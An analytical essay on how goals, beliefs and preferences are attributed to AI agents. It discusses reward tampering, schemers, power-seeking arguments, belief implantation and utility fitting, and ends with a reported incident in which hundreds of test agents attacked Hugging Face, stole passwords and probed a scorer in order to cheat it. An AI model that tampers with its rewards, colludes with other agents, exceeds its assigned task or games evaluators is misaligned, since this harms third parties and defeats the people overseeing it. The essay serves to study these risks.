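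The robot would then have a reason to take control of its own rewards. A first-person account of the argument in The Decoder explains the danger of an agent that wants its camera to see a particular number for ever. The agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so it would compete with people for energy.

The argument applies to agents that form hypotheses about where their rewards come from and plan ways to test them. The CoinRun agents didn't do this. They ran past the coin and so missed the reward, which shows that training on a reward doesn't always produce an agent that pursues reward. A more advanced robot might also regard the photograph as spoiling its evidence, just as holding a thermometer over a kettle spoils its use for measuring the weather. But the robot must already assume that rewards are evidence of something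 else, and it can't learn that from the rewards alone. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including making agents imitate people and making them care only about the near future, but have concerns about all of them.

Philosophers have a similar problem about what mental states represent. Where frogs live, small black dots in the air are usually flies, so a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch equally many flies. Jerry Fodor, whom Belrose and Pope quote, called this the disjunction problem. Natural selection can't favour one frog over the other, just as training with the coin at the end of every level couldn't favour agents whose goal was the coin. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Alexander Rosenberg replied that Fodor was wrong to assume that a frog has a perfectly definite inner goal. Belrose and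 Pope agree with Rosenberg and say the same about artificial agents. On their view, a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters.

This seems right for frogs. If someone flicks a lead pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it, we can say that it mistook the pellet for a fly or that it correctly hit a black dot, and nothing else we want to know depends on the answer. The robot's case differs because the robot can act on the later links in the chain by holding up a photograph, whereas a frog can't make black dots. Once the robot has that option, it will behave differently depending on whether it aims at parcels or at the camera's reading. The designer needs to know which goal it has, whatever philosophers decide about representation, and he can't find out from its training record if it never had the option in training.

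### Arguments that count goals

If many goals fit the training data, we might try to predict which kind an agent will have by asking which kind is most common. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a counting argument starts from the premise that we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and concludes that we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith applies this reasoning to schemers, AI systems that behave well in training because they plan to gain power later. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to behave well for now. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that would do well in training.

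Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of this argument. In it, a neural network learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and almost all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers to most of the others. By the same reasoning, we should expect the network to fail on new sums, but networks trained in this way do generalise. Networks that fail to generalise are still possible, since other researchers have deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

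According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is to give every possibility the same probability, which makes the result depend on how we divide the possibilities, as it did with the two shades of blue. The probability of a schemer is one half if the only possibilities are "schemer" and "not a schemer", but close to one if we list every long-term goal separately.

One could defend a particular way of dividing up an agent's goals by arguing that we should count whatever explains its behaviour. Some writers picture an advanced AI as having a general engine for achieving goals and a separate slot that contains the goal. If such systems worked that way, the slot's contents would explain the behaviour, and it might make sense to count them. Belrose and Pope think this design is unlikely, because training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They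 regard talk of goals as a way to summarise patterns of behaviour, so on their view there is no separate set of goals to count.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, on which there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we know why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that people once felt the same way about networks that merely memorise their examples. A defender could say that engineers learned to avoid memorisation through years of trial and error, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The parody is also limited because the new sums were of the same kind as the old ones. The CoinRun agents were trained on varied levels too, and their behaviour revealed a different goal only when someone moved the coin. So the adding network's success shows that counting is a poor way to predict what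 a network will learn, but not that a network will learn the intended goal when the training data fit several.

A related claim is that most goals would lead an agent to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued for a version of this in 2021, defining power as having more options available. Claims like this depend on how we individuate outcomes. Suppose a robot can shut down, or stay on and then either clean or make deliveries. If we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 2/3 chance that the robot should stay on. Now suppose it can display any one of ten messages as it shuts down. The chance that it should stay on falls to 2/12 if we count these as ten outcomes, but remains 2/3 if we count them as one. To choose between the two figures, we have to say whether the robot could care which message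 it displays.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes the measure over goals explicit and works out what follows. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world might be. We sample these desires at random, subject to three conditions: we expect each possible world to satisfy them equally well, our uncertainty is symmetric around that expected value, and learning how much Sia values one world tells us nothing about how much she values another. Then, for any two acts A and B, she is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A.

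With three or more acts, though, some are more likely than others to be the best. Suppose we also assume that the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of the expected utility of act A is then

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if she performs A. An act that leads to one world for certain has a standard deviation of σ. An act that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability has one of 0.71σ, because averages are less extreme than single draws. Since the best option in a group is usually an extreme one, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

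The strength of this effect depends on how finely we describe the worlds. Suppose Sia can choose cake, choose bread, or toss a coin for them. If cake and bread are the only outcomes, the toss is worth the average of the two and can never be better than both. But if cake after a toss is a different outcome from cake she picked, as it was for the mother with one treat, the toss has about a 30% chance of being the best option, and the other two have about 35% each. Gallow calls a description small if the same world could result from different acts, and grand if it couldn't. In a grand-world decision with n acts, each act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ probability of being chosen. Gallow notes that Turner and colleagues, like many others who have studied the question formally, assume small worlds.

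Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. The first is towards keeping her present desires, although Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. The second is towards acts that give her more choices later. In replying to comments, Gallow adds that the second bias can conflict with the bias against chance, because an act that leaves more choices open belongs to more plans but has results that are harder to predict. Gallow doesn't know which effect will be stronger in a given decision.

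None of this shows that Sia is likely to seek resources or technology. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates the claim that power would be useful for many goals from the claim that agents with those goals are likely to pursue it. Gallow makes the same distinction with money. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail.

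The hardest condition to accept is that Sia's values for different worlds are unrelated. Someone who values a world with a thousand paperclips would normally place a similar value on one with a thousand and one. Gallow responds by asking critics which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair question for anyone who says that "most" goals lead to power-seeking, since "most" has no definite meaning without a distribution. But a designer who wants to know about his own agent can study which goals his kind of training produces, as Brown and Young did, and has no reason to choose a distribution from first principles.

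### Measuring goal-directedness

Another approach is to test how well a particular goal predicts what a trained agent does. Langosco and colleagues used a simple test of this sort to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal. They compared two explanations of an agent's path across a grid, that it was heading for some square or that it was following fixed responses to whatever was in front of it. They put the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal at 0.9999 when it went straight to a place where the goal used to be, and at 0.0674 when it wandered at random after being moved to a new starting point.

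MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this yes-or-no question with a matter of degree, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They use Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal to a system helps us predict it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose which variables count as the agent's decisions, and a utility function that depends on some target variable.
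2. For each level of success the agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This covers clumsy agents as well as perfect ones, without assuming anything else about them.
3. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent does.
4. Measure how much better it predicts than pure guessing.

For a single decision with n options, this gives

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d) − ln(1/n)]

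where d is what the agent does, E is the average over its behaviour, and π_β chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β represents how reliably the agent pursues the goal.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor is a policy that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG, because it is just as unlikely to be doing so by accident.

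If we don't know the agent's utility function, we can try every utility function that depends on the target variable and take the highest score. The answer then depends on which target we choose. The definition gives these values for three mice.

| What happens | Target: whether it gets the cheese | Target: where it ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the cheese is always on the left, and the mouse always goes left | 0.69 | 0.69 |
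| the cheese is on either side, and the mouse always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| the cheese is on either side, and the mouse always goes to it | 0.69 | 0 |

The first row is like CoinRun before anyone moved the coin. Both goals predict the mouse's behavior perfectly, so the measure can't separate them. It can separate them in the other rows, but only because the cheese moves and we thought to measure both targets. Someone who measured only the cheese would conclude that the mouse in the second row had no goal.

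MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one in the reward function described its behavior better.

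If the target is the agent's own actions, the problem of unlimited redescription returns, and any policy that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the target. For the same reason, they say, we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

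They also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect one variable only through another, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. So as long as the delivery robot can influence its reward only by delivering parcels, it will look at least as goal-directed towards parcels as towards reward, even if it would cover the camera as soon as it could reach it.

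## Whether language models have definite beliefs and preferences

MacDermott and colleagues expected to learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text, but text is most of what a language model produces. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, and is then trained to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers who want to know what it believes or prefers can still ask it the same question thousands of times in different forms, and can read every number inside it while it answers. Nobody has such evidence about Bismarck, so Hempel's boundary question ought to be easier to answer for a language model than for a statesman.

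### Four standards for a belief

Savage inferred a person's beliefs from which events they would rather have a prize depend on. This doesn't work for a language model, because it can't receive the prize and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore suggest looking for beliefs inside the model, as internal states that mark sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce text.

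Herrmann and Levinstein reject the sceptical argument that a language model can't believe anything because all it does is predict words. They say the argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how the system does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people keep track of the truth about many things, partly because this helps them reproduce. A model might likewise keep track of the truth because that helps it predict text. This shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have none.

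The usual tool for looking inside is a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the model's internal numbers as it reads a sentence. The probe never sees the sentence itself, but has to work out from the numbers whether the model treats it as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

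- accuracy: on plain matters where the model should know the answer, the probe's readings are mostly true
- coherence: the readings are roughly consistent, cover combinations of sentences as well as single ones, and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence
- uniformity: the same way of reading the numbers works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers
- use: the representation guides what the model writes

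Accuracy serves the same purpose as Davidson's principle of charity, but it isn't enough, because researchers can test it only on settled facts. For those facts, "true" coincides with "believed by most Westerners" and "easy to check online", just as the coin coincided with the end of the level in CoinRun. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had scored over 80% on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, about chance, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

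Researchers can check whether beliefs are coherent without knowing which are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer is confident that it is either even or odd. But coherence isn't enough to identify what a model believes, because what most Westerners believe is roughly coherent too.

The coherence standard favours individuating beliefs coarsely. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, whereas Hempel's watchman could accept one sentence about the alarm and hesitate over an equivalent one. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence from models or people. But the more a model treats equivalent sentences differently, as the watchman does, the less belief-like its representations are by their standard.

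Uniformity is harder to justify as a requirement for belief. A fragmented mind might represent truth one way for geography and another way for arithmetic, and still act sensibly on both. Herrmann and Levinstein have good reason to hope for uniformity, because they want a representation that researchers can measure and use for predictions on many subjects. A model without it would be harder to interpret, but might still have beliefs.

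### Implanting a false belief

If we don't know what a model believes, it's hard to tell whether a test has measured its beliefs correctly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing 24 false facts, trying to make a model believe each one, and then checking how far they had succeeded. The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Their main method was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this with telling the model the fact in its instructions and with editing particular numbers inside the model.

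To implant a fact, Slocum and colleagues began with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and based the documents on that description, because a single sentence doesn't determine what else is true in that world. If gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the Earth's year might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. Davidson's holism would lead us to expect this difficulty.

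One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested it in several ways, each of which fits a different account of what belongs to a belief set.

| Test | What it counts as a belief |
| --- | --- |
| ask the model how hot the oven should be | what it would say if asked |
| have it write software for an oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs | information it can use in a task, with some of the consequences |
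| argue with it, or tell it to examine its beliefs | what it still accepts after questions and arguments |
| compare its internal numbers for this fact with those for facts it knows | what it has stored as true |

The model trained on invented documents did well on all these tests, except with the most absurd facts. It used the false temperature in its software and estimates. It mostly kept to the false fact when told that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. It also defended the fact through four rounds of debate with another language model, and often tried to persuade its opponent. Editing particular numbers in the model worked badly on all the tests.

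The model that had only read the false fact in its instructions used it in its work about as readily as the trained model did, and a standard probe classified the false fact as true and the real one as false. But the model often gave up the false fact under pressure. Whether it believed that cakes bake at 450°F therefore depends on which row of the table we use. Slocum and colleagues conclude that it "knows" the fact is false and was in effect playing along.

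That is probably right, but requiring a belief to survive debate is too strict a test of belief in general. A woman who loses an argument with a clever lawyer may give up something she had believed for years until then. The instruction to answer from common sense is better evidence, because it contained no argument about cakes. A model that changes its answer after reading that instruction seems to have already had the other answer available.

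*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make models believe facts given in their instructions as firmly as facts they were trained on. It trained a model on invented documents, typically 200 to 500 for each fact, with the fact stated in the instructions each time. The model's beliefs were firmer than those of a model that had only read the fact, but they gave way more easily under repeated challenge than beliefs trained in directly. So a model can hold a fact more or less firmly, with no obvious point at which playing along becomes belief.

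Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When they had it reason at greater length, it showed no consistent tendency to give those facts up. In one case its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still the implanted 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training gives models little practice at criticising their own firm beliefs.

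They also looked for an internal difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, using the true ones to check that the probe they trained wasn't just detecting invented documents, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They tested the probe on each of the 60 facts in turn, after training it to separate true from false on the other 59. The probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five invented earlier events.

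Even a successful probe doesn't prove that a model disbelieves a statement. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe was partly responding to how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A person may likewise remember learning something from a strange source and still believe it.

The tests conflicted most clearly on the gravity law. The trained model used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We can describe this with an access table, like the one for "dreamt". We can say definitely what the model will do with a physics problem and with a text to criticise, but there is no single answer to whether it believes the law. For the more plausible facts, the tests mostly agreed, and "it believes that Dustin Johnson rejected a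 move to LIV Golf" is a fair summary of everything the model did.

But these scores may make the beliefs look more definite than they were. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues discarded the ambiguous answers. The scores therefore show whether a model's definite answers tended to fit the false fact or the true one, but not how many of its answers were definite.

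### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences by a method von Neumann would have recognised. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and in both orders. They then gave each outcome a bell-shaped distribution of utilities with mean μ and variance σ², so that

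P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better a single set of means and variances predicts the choices, the more coherent Mazeika and colleagues take the preferences to be.

The fit improved steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like Maurice's holidays, whereas a model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. *How AI Systems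 Think About Education* (2026) accepts this conclusion and applies the method to schooling.

The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers aren't random. But a set of answers can be free of cycles without revealing how much a model cares about anything, and some of the best-known results depend on amounts. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, they fit a curve to the utility of N units of a good:

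U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two goods have the same a, then N₁ units of one are worth as much as N₂ of the other when N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a). Suppose b differs by 0.5 between two countries. One life in the favoured country is then worth 2.7 lives in the other if a = 0.5, and 12 if a = 0.2. A model could therefore have an alarming exchange rate because it strongly favours one country, or because it does so only slightly but hardly responds to the number of lives. Measuring how partial the model is requires a as well as the exchange rate.

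### What it means when the answers shift

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that survey questions measure anything stable in language models. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. The answers of all five models changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model answers like a Brazilian or like a German, depending on how she formatted the options.

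Mazeika and colleagues had made similar checks and found the opposite. They translated their questions into six other languages, varied the spelling and punctuation, relabelled the options, and put the questions after long stretches of code. For GPT-4o and a smaller version, the fitted utilities correlated highly across all these changes.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. If a change of format moved every answer one step up a four-point scale, the old and new answers would still correlate perfectly, but each answer would have moved by a third of the scale, far more than 0.114. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders before fitting anything, which removes the kind of effect Khan and colleagues were measuring. A model could have a fairly stable ranking of outcomes and still give unstable answers to individual questions. Both studies used models that newer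 ones have replaced, so neither measures how unstable current models are.

Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues do not replicate when a model may answer that it is indifferent. This recalls the woman in Germany who had never compared Nebraska with Wyoming. If preferences are dispositions to choose, forcing a choice measures them correctly, and letting the model say it is indifferent just hides them. But forcing a choice can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks if preferences are judgements.

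Models may also decline to choose because they have learned to. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country's people if asked outright. Neither the denial nor the forced choice settles how the model would divide medicine between two countries if that were its job. Khan and colleagues' other experiment comes closer to showing how models choose when doing a task. It had models compare cover letters rewritten to sound, for instance, more individualist or more collectivist, and those preferences were unstable too.

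Some models answer "A" to a question whichever outcome comes first, and others always answer "B", so the outcome they choose changes with the order. Mazeika and colleagues average the answers over both orders, which turns them into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better. They infer that always giving the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose.

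But a model that can't rank two outcomes would produce the same 50–50 split. We can distinguish this from indifference by slightly improving one of the outcomes, as with the museum's painting and manuscript. Suppose a model answers "A" whether the parrot or a bicycle comes first. If it is indifferent, it should choose a parrot and £100 over the bicycle in either order. If it still always answers "A", its preferences are incomplete. Averaging treats indifference and incompleteness alike, so the improved fit doesn't show which one the model has.

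When a model's answers shift, we can always say that it has a consistent preference between more finely described outcomes, such as "the parrot, listed first". Herb would defend his share purchases in the same way. Calling the shift a habit of answering "A" when unsure is more useful, because it predicts what the model will do with outcomes it has never seen. But this explanation assumes that the shift comes from the planner rather than the reward, which the choices can't confirm.

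Other shifts suggest that the description left something out. Khan and colleagues asked about the cover letters in three settings, with the model as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. A coach might reasonably favour a bolder letter than a manager would, so a model that changes its answer between these roles needn't be inconsistent. It is hard to say the same of a model that changes its answer because it has to write "2" instead of "rather important". So a shift alone doesn't show that a model lacks a preference. We also have to decide whether the new format or role changed anything worth caring about, and for roles the answer is sometimes unclear.

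### Whose preferences they are

Giving a model a different role can greatly change the preferences it seems to have. Mazeika and colleagues also had a model answer as various American politicians, changing only its instructions and not its weights. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it produced as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it produced as Donald Trump.

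We could attribute these preferences to the model, to the character it is playing, or to a single conversation. An actor keeps her own preferences when she plays Macbeth, but a language model may have no preferences apart from those of its characters. The default helpful assistant might be another character, or it might be what training has made the model into. To learn how a company's chatbot will treat its customers, we should study the character that the company's instructions produce, but if we are worried about what other instructions could bring out, we should study the whole range of characters the model can play. The boundary of the agent was unclear in the same way for Abel and colleagues' program with a camera.

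It might be easier to tell whether a model has definite preferences if an experimenter chose them in advance, as Slocum and colleagues chose the beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues did something like this with a smaller model. They simulated citizens from American census data, had six of them vote on each question, and trained the model to choose as the citizens did. The researchers say that this reduced political bias and carried over to new situations. But both the training and a test with 2,550 further questions consisted of forced choices. Testing preferences this way is like teaching a model to say "450°F" and then asking it about more cakes. Having it write oven software would be a better test of that belief, and giving it a budget to spend would be a better test of its preferences. Slocum and colleagues say that their work doesn't cover beliefs about what is good or right.

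### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by themselves. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The Decoder reported that, according to OpenAI, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded instead in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that most of them wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. METR had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including their written reasoning.

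METR's explanation combines a goal with a false belief, as Trevelyan's explanation of Louis XIV did. Each agent had to obtain a secret piece of text by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents soon learned to produce the text without doing the task, within four hours according to Greenblatt's summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But they believed that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had obtained the text and fail them for cheating, when it made no such check. We could not make sense of their interest in the scorer if we attributed only true beliefs to them.

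This is the best evidence for METR's reading. The agents already had the answers, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, likewise told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that after the agents had the answers, they kept coordinating and turned to the scorer. The numbers are less decisive. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and each agent could have several.

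| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| seeing what they could find | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of these agents must have had both of the first two motives. To rank the motives, METR relied on the AI systems' judgement of each agent's main motive, which concerned the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR says it had no time to check the classifications carefully and that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want another agent's record to copy its solution or to see how the scorer had treated it.

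METR also mentions that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. Many may have joined because the others had. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted requests from one another. On this account, the agents that organised the attack had different motives from the hundreds that joined.

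The written reasoning is better evidence than Bismarck's memoirs in one respect, because the agents wrote it before they acted. They also seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read it, so they had less reason to disguise their aims. But METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, and that model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misled METR.

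Some agents took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others. This is some evidence that they cared about the group, but many of them thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. One agent hesitated because it had a large budget left, but agreed after reasoning, "own utility maybe already near zero." The evidence would be stronger if an agent that expected to pass took the same risk.

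Agents also often wrote that their actions were outside their assigned task. In Hempel's terms, the rule was part of their information but usually not part of their total objective, since they knew about it and broke it anyway. METR found a few exceptions, including one agent that refused to join the attack and another that kept using stolen passwords but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

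The difference between the two readings matters in practice, because a company that thinks its agents want answers will guard the answers more closely, which won't stop agents that want to deceive the scorer. To help tell the motives apart, OpenAI could put similar agents in a sealed copy of the test, give them a full description of the scorer, and leave other agents' solutions within reach. Agents mainly interested in the scorer should lose interest in breaking in, while those that want solutions should keep trying. METR couldn't run an experiment like this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut that model down after the attack.
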